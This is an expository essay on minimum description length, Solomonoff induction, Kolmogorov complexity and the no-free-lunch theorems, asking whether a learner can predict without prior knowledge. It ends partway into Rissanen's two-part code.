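# Minimum description length, universal coding and the no-free-lunch theorem: can a learner start without prior knowledge?

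## Learning, codes and the idea of starting with no knowledge

The minimum description length (MDL) principle, used in statistics and machine learning, favors the model that allows the shortest total description of the data, measured in bits. Anyone who finds a regularity in data can use it to describe the data more briefly, so compressing data well is much the same as learning from it well. Jorma Rissanen developed the principle from 1978 onward. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff had already proposed a more ambitious method of prediction, which considers every pattern a computer program could produce and gives the most weight to the shortest programs.

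Minimum description length and universal coding both look like ways to learn about a subject without knowing anything about it beforehand. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others published in the 1990s, seem to rule this out, because under them no learning method beats chance when all logically possible problems count equally. Whether there is a real conflict depends on what "without prior knowledge" means, which can be defined most clearly through the correspondence between codes and probabilities.

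### Why data never settle a prediction

David Hume described the underlying difficulty in his *Enquiry* of 1748, which Hume Texts Online reproduces. Bread of a certain look has nourished people so far, and they expect the next loaf to nourish them too. Hume asked what reasoning leads from the past loaves to the next one, and could not find any. Logic alone cannot supply that reasoning, because nature could change its course without contradiction. Experience cannot supply it either, because an argument from past successes already assumes that the future will resemble the past. In *The Problem of Induction*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Henderson calls that assumption the Uniformity Principle.

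In 1955 Nelson Goodman argued that it isn't enough to assume the future will resemble the past, because one must also say in what respect. He called a thing "grue" if it is examined before a certain future time T and is green, or is not examined before T and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they give different predictions for the first emerald found after T. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* recounts Goodman's argument that the date in the definition of "grue" is no reason to reject it. He defined "bleen" with the colors reversed, and someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would need a date to define green. Goodman's own solution was to prefer "green" because people have used it successfully in many more past generalizations,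 which he called entrenchment. Entrenchment is a fact about the history of a language, so a skeptic can fairly ask why it should bear on the color of emeralds.

In machine learning, one can count the possibilities that remain after seeing some data. artint.info's *Limitations*, a section of an online AI textbook, considers rules that label objects "yes" or "no" based on a fixed number of yes-or-no features. With three features there are 8 possible objects and so 2^8 = 256 possible rules. A learner that has seen the labels of five objects can discard every rule that gets any of them wrong, which leaves eight rules. For each unseen object, four of the eight give the label "yes" and four "no".

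A learner is any procedure that takes in data and returns predictions about further cases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, treat it as a function from data to a classification rule. A hypothesis is one candidate account of the data, such as one of the 256 rules or a single probability distribution. A prior is the set of weights a learner gives to hypotheses before it sees data. Inductive bias is a broader term for whatever makes a learner prefer some predictions about unseen cases over others that fit the data equally well. "Bias" is not a criticism here. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell, quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), argued that a learner without bias cannot go beyond the examples it has already seen. A learner can be biased through its prior or, probably more commonly in practice, by excluding some hypotheses altogether.

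### Codes and probabilities

A code gives each possible message its own string of 0s and 1s. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, by Grünwald, compares two codes for the messages a, b and c. The first uses the codewords 0, 10 and 01. Each message can be recovered on its own, but the string 010 could mean "a, b" or "c, a". The second uses 0, 10 and 11. It is a prefix code, which means that no codeword is the start of another, so a reader going from left to right always knows where one message ends and the next begins.

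Short codewords are in limited supply, because each one uses up all the longer strings that begin with it. Kraft's inequality states the limit exactly. A prefix code with codeword lengths L1, L2, L3 and so on exists if and only if

2^(−L1) + 2^(−L2) + 2^(−L3) + … ≤ 1.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives a short proof using intervals. A codeword can be read as the opening digits of a binary fraction. The fractions that open with 0.10 fill the interval from 1/2 to 3/4, which has length 1/4, or 2^(−2). In general, a codeword of L bits corresponds to an interval of length 2^(−L) between 0 and 1. If no codeword is the beginning of another, the intervals do not overlap, so their lengths cannot add up to more than 1. For the converse, *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) cuts intervals of the required lengths off the line one after another,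 starting from the left. If the widest come first, the point where each interval begins gives its codeword.

Positive numbers that add up to at most 1 can be treated as probabilities. So a code length of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−L), and an outcome of probability p gets a codeword of −log₂ p bits, rounded up to a whole number. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states the standard result that code lengths and probability weights are interchangeable up to that rounding. The rounding hardly matters, because a single codeword can encode a whole sequence of a thousand outcomes, and rounding then adds less than one bit in total. Like most of the field, Grünwald ignores it from there on and lets code lengths be fractions.

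Here are two prefix codes for four symbols, with the probabilities that match them.

| Symbol | Fixed-length code | Probability | Variable-length code | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 00 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| b | 01 | 1/4 | 10 | 1/4 |
| c | 10 | 1/4 | 110 | 1/8 |
| d | 11 | 1/4 | 111 | 1/8 |

Suppose a forecaster announces the probabilities in the last column and the next symbol is d. The log loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to d, here −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits, which is also the length of the codeword for d. Log losses add up over a sequence just as codeword lengths do, so a forecaster's total loss on some data is the length of the data in the forecaster's code.

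If the symbols occur with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the variable-length code uses on average 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits per symbol, which is the entropy of the source. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no uniquely decodable code can have a lower average. The fixed-length code needs 2 bits per symbol, so using the wrong probabilities adds a quarter of a bit per symbol. In general, the average excess equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Cueva (2026) states this rule in *Theory as Data Compression*, an economics paper that ranks theories of human choice by how well they compress experimental data.

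Regret is the extra loss that a predictor incurs on given data compared with a rival. Unlike entropy, which presupposes that the data come from a source with definite probabilities, regret can be calculated without any assumption about where the data came from. On the eight symbols aabacabd, the variable-length code takes 14 bits and the fixed-length code takes 16, so the fixed-length code has a regret of 2 bits. On dddddddd, the variable-length code takes 24 bits and the fixed-length code still takes 16, so the variable-length code has a regret of 8 bits. The rival is usually the best member of a class, chosen after the data are known.

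Grünwald uses three sequences of 10,000 bits to show how much a code can save. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print. The second has about four 0s to every 1 and no other pattern, and a code that matches those proportions needs roughly 7,200 bits. The third comes from tosses of a fair coin and almost certainly can't be compressed much. For any code fixed in advance, at most a fraction 2^(−k) of all sequences of this length can be shortened by more than k bits, so the chance of saving more than 20 bits on the coin tosses is less than one in a million.

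The code must be fixed in advance because, once the tosses are known, anybody can design a code that gives that sequence the codeword 1.

### Every prior is a code, and every code is a prior

The same correspondence applies to hypotheses. If a learner's prior gives a hypothesis a weight of 1/32, there is a code that gives it a 5-bit codeword, and vice versa.

In the emerald example, suppose "all emeralds are green" has a 3-bit codeword and "all emeralds are grue" has an 8-bit one. The matching prior favors green by 2^5, or 32 to 1. Observing a thousand green emeralds before T leaves these odds unchanged, because both hypotheses implied each observation with certainty. The forecast for the first emerald after T therefore comes entirely from the code. If the two codewords were swapped, the same thousand emeralds would leave the learner expecting a blue one at 32 to 1.

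Nobody can therefore follow the advice to "prefer short descriptions" until someone has chosen a code. Grünwald makes this point about early versions of MDL, in which researchers simply chose codes for hypotheses because the codes seemed reasonable. He notes that the same hypothesis can have a very long description in one code and quite a short one in another, so the method is in danger of becoming arbitrary. Much of the later work on MDL consists of attempts to choose the code on principle.

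An example in the textbook at artint.info suggests that whether a hypothesis is simple depends on the language used to state it. Take three yes-or-no features x, y and z, and define three new ones: a is true when an odd number of x, y and z are true, b when exactly one of x and y is, and c when exactly one of y and z is. Either set of features describes every object completely. The rule "an odd number of x, y and z are true" needs a large decision tree in the old features, but in the new ones it is just a. Meanwhile y, which was a single feature, becomes "an odd number of a, b and c are true". This is the same problem as green and grue, without the dates or colors. The textbook treats it as a minor worry, because languages have evolved to be useful and people record data in forms that make learning easier. That is a reasonable answer for everyday practice, but it implies that some of the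 knowledge was already in the language.

### What "without prior knowledge" can mean

Taken literally, starting with no knowledge means starting with no assumptions. No learner that makes predictions can do this, since any fixed procedure from data to predictions favours some of the possibilities consistent with the data over others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald regard this as the sound lesson of the no-free-lunch theorems. Treating all possibilities alike is also a strong assumption, because it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. For example, the fixed-length code for binary sequences of length n gives each sequence the probability 2^(−n), so the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever came before. A learner with this prior could see a million 0s and still put the chance of another 0 at one half.

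People who speak of learning without prior knowledge usually mean that the learner has no assumptions specific to a field. It applies the same prior to star catalogs, share prices and English prose, without tuning it for any of them. Mitchell's list of useful biases separates factual knowledge of the domain from a general bias toward simplicity. A learner with only the general bias still has an inductive bias but no knowledge of the field, and the claim that it will do well is a claim about what the fields have in common.

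In terms of regret, starting with no knowledge can also mean that the learner does nearly as well as any member of a stated class of alternatives, whatever the data are. The two codes in the table show how this can work. The sender uses whichever code is shorter for the data and adds one bit at the start to identify it. The message for aabacabd then takes 15 bits and the one for dddddddd takes 17, each one bit more than with the better code alone. The regret is still one bit for a sequence of a billion symbols. With 1,024 codes to choose from, identifying the code takes ten bits. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the source of the symbols and holds even if an adversary picks them.

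The guarantee does not ensure that any of the rival codes is good. If all 1,024 compress the data badly, the learner does too, and it may use up to ten more bits than the best of them. The learner therefore still depends on an assumption, which is now made in choosing the class of codes. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call such a guarantee model-relative, where "model" means the class, and they think it is the right thing to ask of a learning method. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) adds that no class has an absolute justification, one that would hold whatever the world is like.

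In coding theory, a universal code is a single code that is nearly as short, on any data, as the best code in a stated class, which may be quite small. The code with the one-bit announcement is universal relative to the two codes in the table. No code can be short on all data, although the word "universal" can also be misread that way. Under Kraft's inequality, once the sum has reached 1, shortening one codeword requires lengthening another.

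Solomonoff's method is universal in a much wider sense, since it is compared with every predictor that a computer could run. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) sets out the corresponding idea for codes, starting from the set of all prefix codes that a computer could decode. This set is too large for the announcement to be a position in a short numbered list. The announcement has to be a computer program, and its length depends on the programming language.

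## 1963 to 1978: predicting with all computer programs at once

Solomonoff came to the idea of learning with programs through the problem of continuing a sequence when only its beginning is known. He raised this problem in 1956, at the Dartmouth summer meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. The computer scientist John McCarthy suggested imagining a machine that prints the known part and then continues, and using its next symbols as the forecast. According to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011), the participants did not take the suggestion further. Countless machines can print the same beginning and then continue differently, so the method gives no definite forecast until someone decides how much weight to give each machine.

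Solomonoff decided to count every possible explanation of the data, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. He had known the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in Chicago, and he wanted a more general theory than Carnap's, which tried to base probability on logic. He published a technical report in November 1960 and then a long paper, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964). The paper offered four versions of the theory and, by his own account, few rigorous results.

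One fault of the early versions was that the weights summed to infinity. There are 2^n strings of n bits. If each counts as a program with weight 2^(−n), the programs of each length have a total weight of 1, and there are infinitely many lengths. Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Inductive Reasoning and Kolmogorov Complexity*, note that even the sum for a single string could be infinite, and that Solomonoff used correction terms against this. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights sum to at most 1, by Kraft's inequality. Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov in Moscow, gave the theory a rigorous form along these lines in 1970 and 1971, and most later accounts use it.

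### Feeding a computer random bits

Levin's version uses a computer that reads a stream of bits one at a time and writes another stream, which it cannot erase. A fair coin supplies the input. Every string x then has a definite probability, M(x), of appearing at the start of the output.

A program for x is a string of input bits after which the output begins with x. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, adds that without its last bit the string must not yet have this effect, since otherwise the sum would count the same event twice. The coin produces a particular program p, of |p| bits, with probability 2^(−|p|). Therefore

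M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p for x.

A string with a 10-bit program has a probability of at least 1/1,024, however long the string itself is.

A toy machine with three rules shows how predictions come out of this.

- If the first input bit is 0, the machine copies the rest of the input to the output.
- If the input begins with 10, it prints 0s forever.
- If the input begins with 11, it prints 010101… forever.

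Only copying can produce 0110, and it takes the 5-bit program 00110, so the probability of 0110 is 1/32. The programs 00000 and 10 both produce 0000, so its probability is 1/32 + 1/4 = 9/32. For five 0s the sum is 1/64 + 1/4 = 17/64. The probability that a fifth 0 follows the first four is therefore 17/64 divided by 9/32, or 17/18. After ten 0s, the probability of another is 1,025/1,026.

A weighted mixture of three predictors gives the same numbers. The first is a fair coin with weight 1/2, the second always predicts 0 and has weight 1/4, and the third predicts strict alternation and has weight 1/4. The data 0000 rule out alternation, leave "always 0" at 1/4, and reduce the fair coin's weight to 1/32, because the coin gave those four symbols a probability of 1/16. The odds are now 8 to 1 in favor of "always 0", so the probability of another 0 is 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18, as before.

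For every machine T, a universal machine has a fixed opening string after which it treats the remaining input as T would, much as a computer can run programs in another language once it has an interpreter. If the opening string for T is r bits long, T enters the mixture with weight 2^(−r). The resulting M is called the universal prior, and the universal machine used to define it is called the reference machine. Solomonoff induction predicts with this prior. After seeing x, it assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to the next symbol being 1.

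*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) states that feeding random input to universal machines yields the same family of priors as a direct mixture over everything such machines can do, provided a computer can calculate the mixture's weights. The family is the same even if a biased coin generates the input.

M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x), whereas the two would be equal for an ordinary probability distribution. The shortfall arises because some programs print x and then compute forever without printing anything more. Mathematicians call a function with this kind of shortfall a semimeasure. Solomonoff disliked the shortfall and rescaled the two values to remove it, a step he defended in a long technical argument with Levin and the logician Robert Solovay.

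### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs it. Of Grünwald's three sequences, the repeated 0001 has very low complexity, and the complexity of the coin tosses is almost certainly close to their full length of 10,000 bits.

Solomonoff had introduced this quantity only as an aid in defining his prior. Kolmogorov, who was interested in information and randomness, found it independently in 1963 and 1964. It became known as Kolmogorov complexity, although Kolmogorov acknowledged Solomonoff's priority. Solomonoff's papers had received little attention until Kolmogorov began citing them in 1968. Shannon's entropy measures the average information from a source, whereas Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single string. It also defines a string as random if no program shorter than the string outputs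 it. The logician Per Martin-Löf showed that such strings pass every statistical test a computer could carry out. Gregory Chaitin, the third inventor, published a definition in 1969. In 1975 he also arrived, independently of Levin and Péter Gács, at the version in which no program is the beginning of another.

The universal prior adds up all the programs for a string, while Kolmogorov complexity uses only the shortest. Levin's result, which Li and Vitányi prove in full, is that for a prior over complete finite strings, minus the logarithm of a string's probability equals its complexity, up to a constant that is the same for all strings. A string with no short program therefore can't be probable just because a great many long programs produce it. For the sequence version M, Gács and Vitányi give a slightly looser bound. The gap is at most twice the logarithm of the complexity, or about 20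 bits for a complexity of 1,000 bits. A forecaster who uses only the shortest program will therefore not usually be far from one who averages over all of them.

No computer can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string x. The obvious method is to run every program shorter than x and see which ones print x. However long they run, some will still not have finished, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which of them ever will. *Algorithmic Probability* (Solomonoff, 2009) gives the example of a tiny program that takes a whole number, halves it if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds one, and repeats this until the result is 4 or less. The loop had ended for every starting number up to sixty million, but nobody was certain that it always would. A computer can therefore find shorter and shorter programs for x but usually cannot tell whether it has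 found the shortest.

### The regret bound

The main guarantee for the universal prior takes two lines to prove. Let w be the weight of some predictor in the mixture, and let P(x) be the probability which that predictor gives to the whole sequence x. M(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and w × P(x) is one of them. Therefore

M(x) ≥ w × P(x), and so

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) − log₂ w.

The left side of the second line is the mixture's total log loss on x, and −log₂ P(x) is the predictor's. The mixture's regret against any member is therefore at most −log₂ w. This bound holds for every sequence of every length, even if an adversary chooses the sequence.

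Suppose a predictor has a 50-bit description and therefore a weight of 2^(−50), or roughly one in a quadrillion. The mixture needs at most 50 more bits than this predictor to encode a whole sequence, however long it is. If the predictor encodes a million symbols in 600,000 bits, the mixture needs at most 600,050.

If the predictor is always certain and always right, its loss is zero, so the mixture's total loss is at most 50 bits. The mixture loses at least one bit whenever it gives a probability of 1/2 or less to the symbol that comes next, so this can happen at most 50 times, even in an endless sequence.

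The 50 bits play the same role as the ten bits that identify one code among 1,024, except that the list now includes every predictor a computer can run. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* gives an extreme example: if a computer could simulate the reader, the mixture would contain an exact copy of the reader, with a very low weight because the copy is so complex. Solomonoff induction's loss can therefore exceed the reader's by at most the length of the copy's description. That length would be enormous, and a bound with a large extra loss is of little use when data are limited. Someone who gives each of 40 binary symbols a probability of 1/2 loses 40 bits, so a guarantee of losing at most 50 bits more than a perfect predictor is worthless on a sequence that short.

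### Solomonoff's theorem of 1978

The regret bound only compares Solomonoff induction with rival predictors, which may all be poor. In 1978 Solomonoff proved a theorem about how close the method's forecasts come to the true probabilities, for data from a source whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The theorem depends on the inequality in the first line of the proof above, which he credited to Levin.

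The error at each step is the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities that the next symbol is 1. Solomonoff's *Abstracts of Selected Publications* gives −½ ln w as an upper limit on the expected sum of these errors over an infinite sequence, where w is a constant that acts as the source's weight in the prior. If the shortest program for the source is K bits long, the limit is approximately ½ K ln 2, or about 17.3 when K is 50.

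The theorem follows from the regret bound. The expected regret against the true source at each step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the source's probabilities and the forecast. Measured with natural logarithms, this divergence is at least twice the squared difference between the source's probability and the forecast. The total expected regret is at most K bits, or K ln 2 in natural units, so the expected sum of the squared differences is at most (K ln 2)/2.

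A forecast that is wrong by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total. With a 50-bit source, the expected number of such forecasts in an infinite sequence is therefore at most about 1,730. Gács and Vitányi describe a sequence whose even-numbered symbols are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered symbols come from coin tosses. The forecasts approach 1/2 at the odd positions and certainty about the next digit of π at the even positions, although nobody has told the learner about π or the alternation.

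The theorem limits the total error but does not determine when the errors occur. Solomonoff considered a system that has answered many algebra questions, with very small errors by the end, and suddenly gets questions about linguistics. The system can then be expected to make large errors. This is consistent with the theorem, because a source that can answer questions on both subjects has a much longer description than one that can answer only algebra questions, and the limit on the total error is correspondingly higher. Anyone who sees only the algebra questions cannot know that the limit is so high.

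Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, describes the results as a partial solution to the old statistical problem of where a prior should come from. One universal prior can replace any prior a computer could calculate and give almost the same predictions. In that sense the learner needs no knowledge of the field. It still assumes that the source is computable, and the theorem gives no limit if it isn't. In 1985 the statistician Mark Schervish remarked that nature, as far as he knew, was not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are".

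Sterkenburg turns the remark around by arguing that people can use only methods they can compute, so it is much safer to assume that the rival methods are computable than that the world is. The regret bound needs only the first assumption. He compares this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defense of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can guarantee that induction will succeed, but tried to show that it succeeds whenever any method can.

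### The invariance theorem

All these program lengths depend on the reference machine. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each proved an invariance theorem that limits the dependence. Write C_U(x) for the length of the shortest program for x on machine U. There is a universal machine U such that, for every machine T, some constant c satisfies

C_U(x) ≤ C_T(x) + c for every string x.

Li and Vitanyi prove it by construction. They number all machines and build U so that when its input starts with n 0s and a 1, it runs machine n on the rest of the input. Adding this prefix turns any program for machine n into a program for U that is n + 1 bits longer, so c = n + 1 for every x. Two universal machines can each simulate the other, so their complexities differ by at most a constant that is the same for all strings. For two ordinary programming languages, the constant is about the length of an interpreter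 for one written in the other. By the regret bound, the total log losses of two universal priors on the same data also differ by at most a constant.

The theorem sets no limit on the size of the constant. If the constant is 1,000 bits, the theorem is not useful for strings of 200 bits. Sterkenburg points out that the order of choices also matters. If one chooses two machines first, the difference between their complexities per symbol shrinks to zero as the sequence gets longer, but if one starts with the sequence, one can find two machines whose complexities for it differ by any amount. For example, one machine could have a rule that prints that sequence on input 1, which is the same trick as designing a code after seeing the coin tosses. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that two universal priors make the same predictions in the long run on every sequence. Researchers still disagree about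 whether some reference machine is more natural than the others.

### Putnam's argument

In 1963, a year before Solomonoff's long paper, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Carnap. He argued that no computable method of prediction can learn every computable pattern. In Sterkenburg's restatement, Putnam required a universal method of induction to eventually pick up any pattern that a computer could generate, and to be something a computer could carry out.

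For any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence that it fails to predict. If the predictor's probability that the first symbol is 1 is above 1/2, the first symbol is 0, and otherwise it is 1. Each later symbol is chosen by the same rule, using the predictor's probability given the symbols so far. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. The predictor never gives the actual next symbol a probability above 1/2, so its forecasts never converge to the truth. It loses at least one bit per symbol, while a predictor that uses this rule to generate the sequence loses nothing, so the first predictor's regret grows without limit.

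After n symbols, of which k were 1s, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next symbol is 1. At the start this is 1/2, so the recipe makes the first symbol 1. The probability of another 1 is then 2/3, so the second symbol is 0. It returns to 1/2, making the third symbol 1, and then rises to 3/5, making the fourth 0. The resulting sequence, 101010…, has a simple pattern, but Laplace's rule never gives the correct next symbol a probability of more than 1/2.

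Adding a predictor for 101010… to the method does not solve the problem. The repaired method is still a computable predictor, so the recipe produces a new sequence that defeats it, and the same happens after every further repair. For a sophisticated predictor, the sequence may look patternless and take a very long time to compute, but it always exists.

The same construction shows that M cannot be computable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, assume that M is computable and apply the construction to it. Each new symbol then has a probability of at most 1/2 under M, so the first t symbols together have a probability of at most 2^(−t). But if M is computable, the sequence is too, so some program produces it. If that program is 50 bits long, M gives every opening part of the sequence a probability of at least 2^(−50). This is a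 contradiction, because the first 51 symbols have a probability of at most 2^(−51).

### Levin's way around the argument

The mixture over all computable predictors is not computable because computing it would require a list of them, and no program can produce such a list. A similar argument applies to functions that take a whole number and return one. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on that return an answer for every input. Then g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable and return an answer for every input, so it would have to be on the list. But g differs from each fₙ at input n, so it cannot be on the list.

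The argument fails if the list may include programs that sometimes run forever. Anyone can list all programs by listing all texts in the programming language. If fₙ(n) never returns an answer, then g(n) never does either, so g can be on the list without contradiction. Levin's semimeasures apply the same idea to probabilities. They correspond to all machines with random input, including machines that may stop printing.

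A computer can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−|p|) to a running total whenever a program p has finished printing x. The total never decreases, and it approaches M(x). Functions that can be approximated this way are called semicomputable from below. M is a semimeasure of this kind, and for every other such semimeasure there is a positive constant c such that M is always at least c times that semimeasure. Li and Vitanyi note that no computable measure dominates all computable measures in this way, which was one reason for introducing the larger class of semimeasures that are semicomputable from below. A slightly weaker notion of computability seems to be enough to satisfy both of Putnam's demands.

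The difficulty returns in turning probabilities into predictions. The forecast for 1 after x is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and a computer can approach both numbers only from below. Suppose the running totals are 0.03 for x1 and 0.04 for x, so the forecast is 3/4. Later some long-running program prints x0, which raises the total for x to 0.1 and lowers the forecast to 3/10, and another program may raise the forecast again.

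Leike and Hutter proved that no method can approximate the forecasts from below, with estimates that only rise toward the true value. Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof. Suppose that such estimates were available. The sequence that consists only of 1s is computable, so after enough 1s the forecast for another 1 must go above 1/2. A computer could recognize when this happens, because an estimate above 1/2 never falls back. It could therefore build a sequence by adding 1s until the forecast for another 1 is above 1/2, putting a 0 there instead, and repeating this forever. This sequence would be computable, but the forecasts would give every 0 a probability below 1/2 and so never converge. That contradicts the guarantee that Solomonoff induction learns all computable sequences.

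The forecasts are only limit-computable, which means that a program can produce estimates that converge to the right value, but nobody can tell how far off the current estimate is. Leike and Hutter compare this process to an algorithm that can be stopped at any time for a preliminary answer.

| Kind of quantity | What a computer can provide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | An estimate to any accuracy requested | A forecast by Laplace's rule |
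| Semicomputable from below | Estimates that never fall and approach the value | M(x) |
| Limit-computable | Estimates that eventually settle, perhaps after rising and falling | M(x1)/M(x) |

Solomonoff's rescaled prior is also only limit-computable. Leike and Hutter show that removing the programs that stop printing, instead of rescaling, can give a prior that is not even limit-computable for some reference machines.

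Putnam's construction also shows that no limit-computable predictor can compete with all limit-computable predictors, once a limit-computable sequence takes the place of the computable one. Sterkenburg notes that the two proofs together extend this result to every higher level of the standard hierarchy of uncomputable functions.

### What an uncomputable predictor is good for

Someone using Solomonoff induction has to stop refining the estimate at some point and make a prediction. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction gives a fairly simple program whose output the predictor never learns to predict. If the rule is not computable, nobody can follow it. Sterkenburg concludes that Putnam's two demands cannot both be met and that there is no universal method of prediction.

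He also rejects the suggestion that Levin's version is the best available compromise, arguing that one could just as well say it fails on both counts. If computability does not matter, the plain mixture over all computable measures, which Solomonoff had already described in 1964, would be a simpler choice and a proper probability distribution.

The theory's defenders accept the mathematics. Gács and Vitányi agree that the criticism is justified, since the formula is uncomputable while the sources it predicts are computable, but they think one cannot expect both to meet the same restrictions. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, go much further and hold that Solomonoff arguably solved the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, describe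 Solomonoff induction as a formal optimum for inference in the limit of infinite computing power, but say it is not a practical algorithm.

Solomonoff came to regard uncomputability as a desirable feature. Since every computable method misses some computable pattern, a method that misses none must be uncomputable. He argued that in practice it is enough to know how well an approximation will predict new data, which a forecaster can estimate by testing it on held-out data. The forecaster rarely needs to know how far the approximation is from the ideal.

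That advice is sensible, but it would apply equally to a method unrelated to Solomonoff's theory. Sterkenburg adds that any computable method counts as an early approximation to Solomonoff induction for some choice of reference machine. The instruction to approximate the ideal therefore rules out no computable method, and every approximation that stops at a finite stage loses the guarantee that made the ideal attractive.

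The theory's defenders have a better case when they use it to measure how much prior knowledge can help. By the regret bound, a specialist whose method fits in a 50-bit program can never gain more than 50 bits over a learner that started with the universal prior. The bound holds even though that learner is uncomputable. But statisticians have to choose between methods they can actually run, and the bound doesn't help them do that.

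## 1968 to 1996: choosing models by total code length

Solomonoff induction is uncomputable because it considers every program, including those that never finish. The minimum description length principle becomes practical when the language for describing data is much weaker than a programming language. Grünwald sets two requirements for such a language. A computer must be able to find the shortest description of any data, and the language must still compress many of the sequences that people would call regular. It will fail to compress other regular sequences. For example, a language that can only state how often each symbol occurs cannot compress the binary digits of π, although a short program prints them. But no computable method finds every regularity, and a statistician can use knowledge of the field to decide which ones the language should cover.

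Suppose a coin comes up heads in 70 of 100 tosses, and we want to know whether it is fair. The code for a fair coin uses one bit per toss, or 100 bits. The code for a coin with a 0.7 probability of heads uses 0.51 bits for each head and 1.74 for each tail, or 88.1 bits in total. No other coin gives a shorter code for these tosses. But the sender chose 0.7 after counting the heads, and a receiver who does not know the count cannot decode the message. The comparison therefore has to include the extra bits needed to supply this information, and there are several ways to calculate them.

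### Wallace and Boulton's classification program

In *An information measure for classification* (1968), Wallace and Boulton chose between models by total code length, ten years before Rissanen did. They worked on sorting objects, such as animal specimens, into classes by their measurements. Existing methods used different measures of similarity and gave different classes, and users had to pick whichever result seemed most useful. Wallace and Boulton proposed that the best classification is the one that gives the briefest record of all the measurements.

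Their record begins with the number of classes, a name for each class and a description of the typical measurements in it. For each object it then gives the class name and the measurements, in a code suited to that class. Common classes get short names. Adding classes always shortens the records of the individual objects, because narrower classes fit them more closely, so fit alone cannot determine how many classes there should be. But every new class also needs a name and a description, and eventually these take more bits than the class saves. The program, called SNOB, ran on a computer at the University of Sydney, and in its first tests its classifications agreed well with conventional taxonomy.

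They also worked out how precisely to state the average measurement in a class. Extra digits lengthen the description of the class, but too few lengthen the records of its members. For n measurements with a standard deviation of σ, the best spacing between the values available for stating the average is σ√(12/n), which is one standard deviation for 12 measurements and a tenth of one for 1,200.

The description of the classes amounts to a prior, as does any code for hypotheses. Wallace and Boulton expected the objection that nobody can know such a prior. They answered that they had only assumed every value to be equally likely within a range suggested by the data, and that most of the description's length came from the precision of the parameters rather than the shape of the prior. Their method became known as minimum message length. *A General Objective for Inductive Inference* (Wallace and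 Georgeff, 1983) extended it to theories in general, defining an explanation as one binary string that specifies a theory and another that specifies how well the theory fits the data. The method is openly Bayesian, and its users have to state their prior.

### Rissanen's version

Jorma Rissanen, an engineer at IBM, introduced minimum description length in 1978. He was inspired mainly by Kolmogorov's work on complexity and the statistician Hirotugu Akaike's 1973 criterion for choosing models. According to Grünwald, Rissanen learned of Wallace's work before publishing but developed his own ideas mostly independently. Wallace had not heard of Kolmogorov complexity in 1968.

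The two methods often give similar results, but Rissanen would not assume that any of the models was true, or even that a probability distribution had generated the data. He wrote in 1989 that deductions from such an assumption "may be entertaining but quite irrelevant to the task at hand". He treated a model as a language for describing useful properties of the data. Similarly, noise is whatever part of the data the model cannot compress, though another model might.

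This attitude suits much of applied statistics. Some spam filters work well even though they falsely assume that the words of a message are independent of each other. A Bayesian who uses such a model has to assign probabilities that sum to 1 to hypotheses that are all known to be wrong. Codes avoid this difficulty because they are compared by length and are neither true nor false. Rissanen's followers still check that their methods would find the true distribution if the model contained it, but they treat this as a sanity check and do not design the methods around it.

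Grünwald uses the same distinction to answer critics who ask what good simple models are in a complex world. He regards the preference for short descriptions as a strategy for small samples, not a claim that the world is simple. Suppose that the data follow an exponential curve with some noise and that the statistician can only fit polynomials. With few data points, minimum description length selects a polynomial of low degree. As more data arrive, it selects polynomials of higher degree, which follow the curve more closely, though none of them is the true curve. Whether this strategy predicts well is a separate question.

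### The two-part code

Rissanen's paper of 1978 used a two-part code, which states a hypothesis H first and then the data D with the help of that hypothesis. The best hypothesis is the one that minimizes

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the length of the codeword for the hypothesis and L(D | H) is −log₂ P(D | H), the log loss of the hypothesis on the data.

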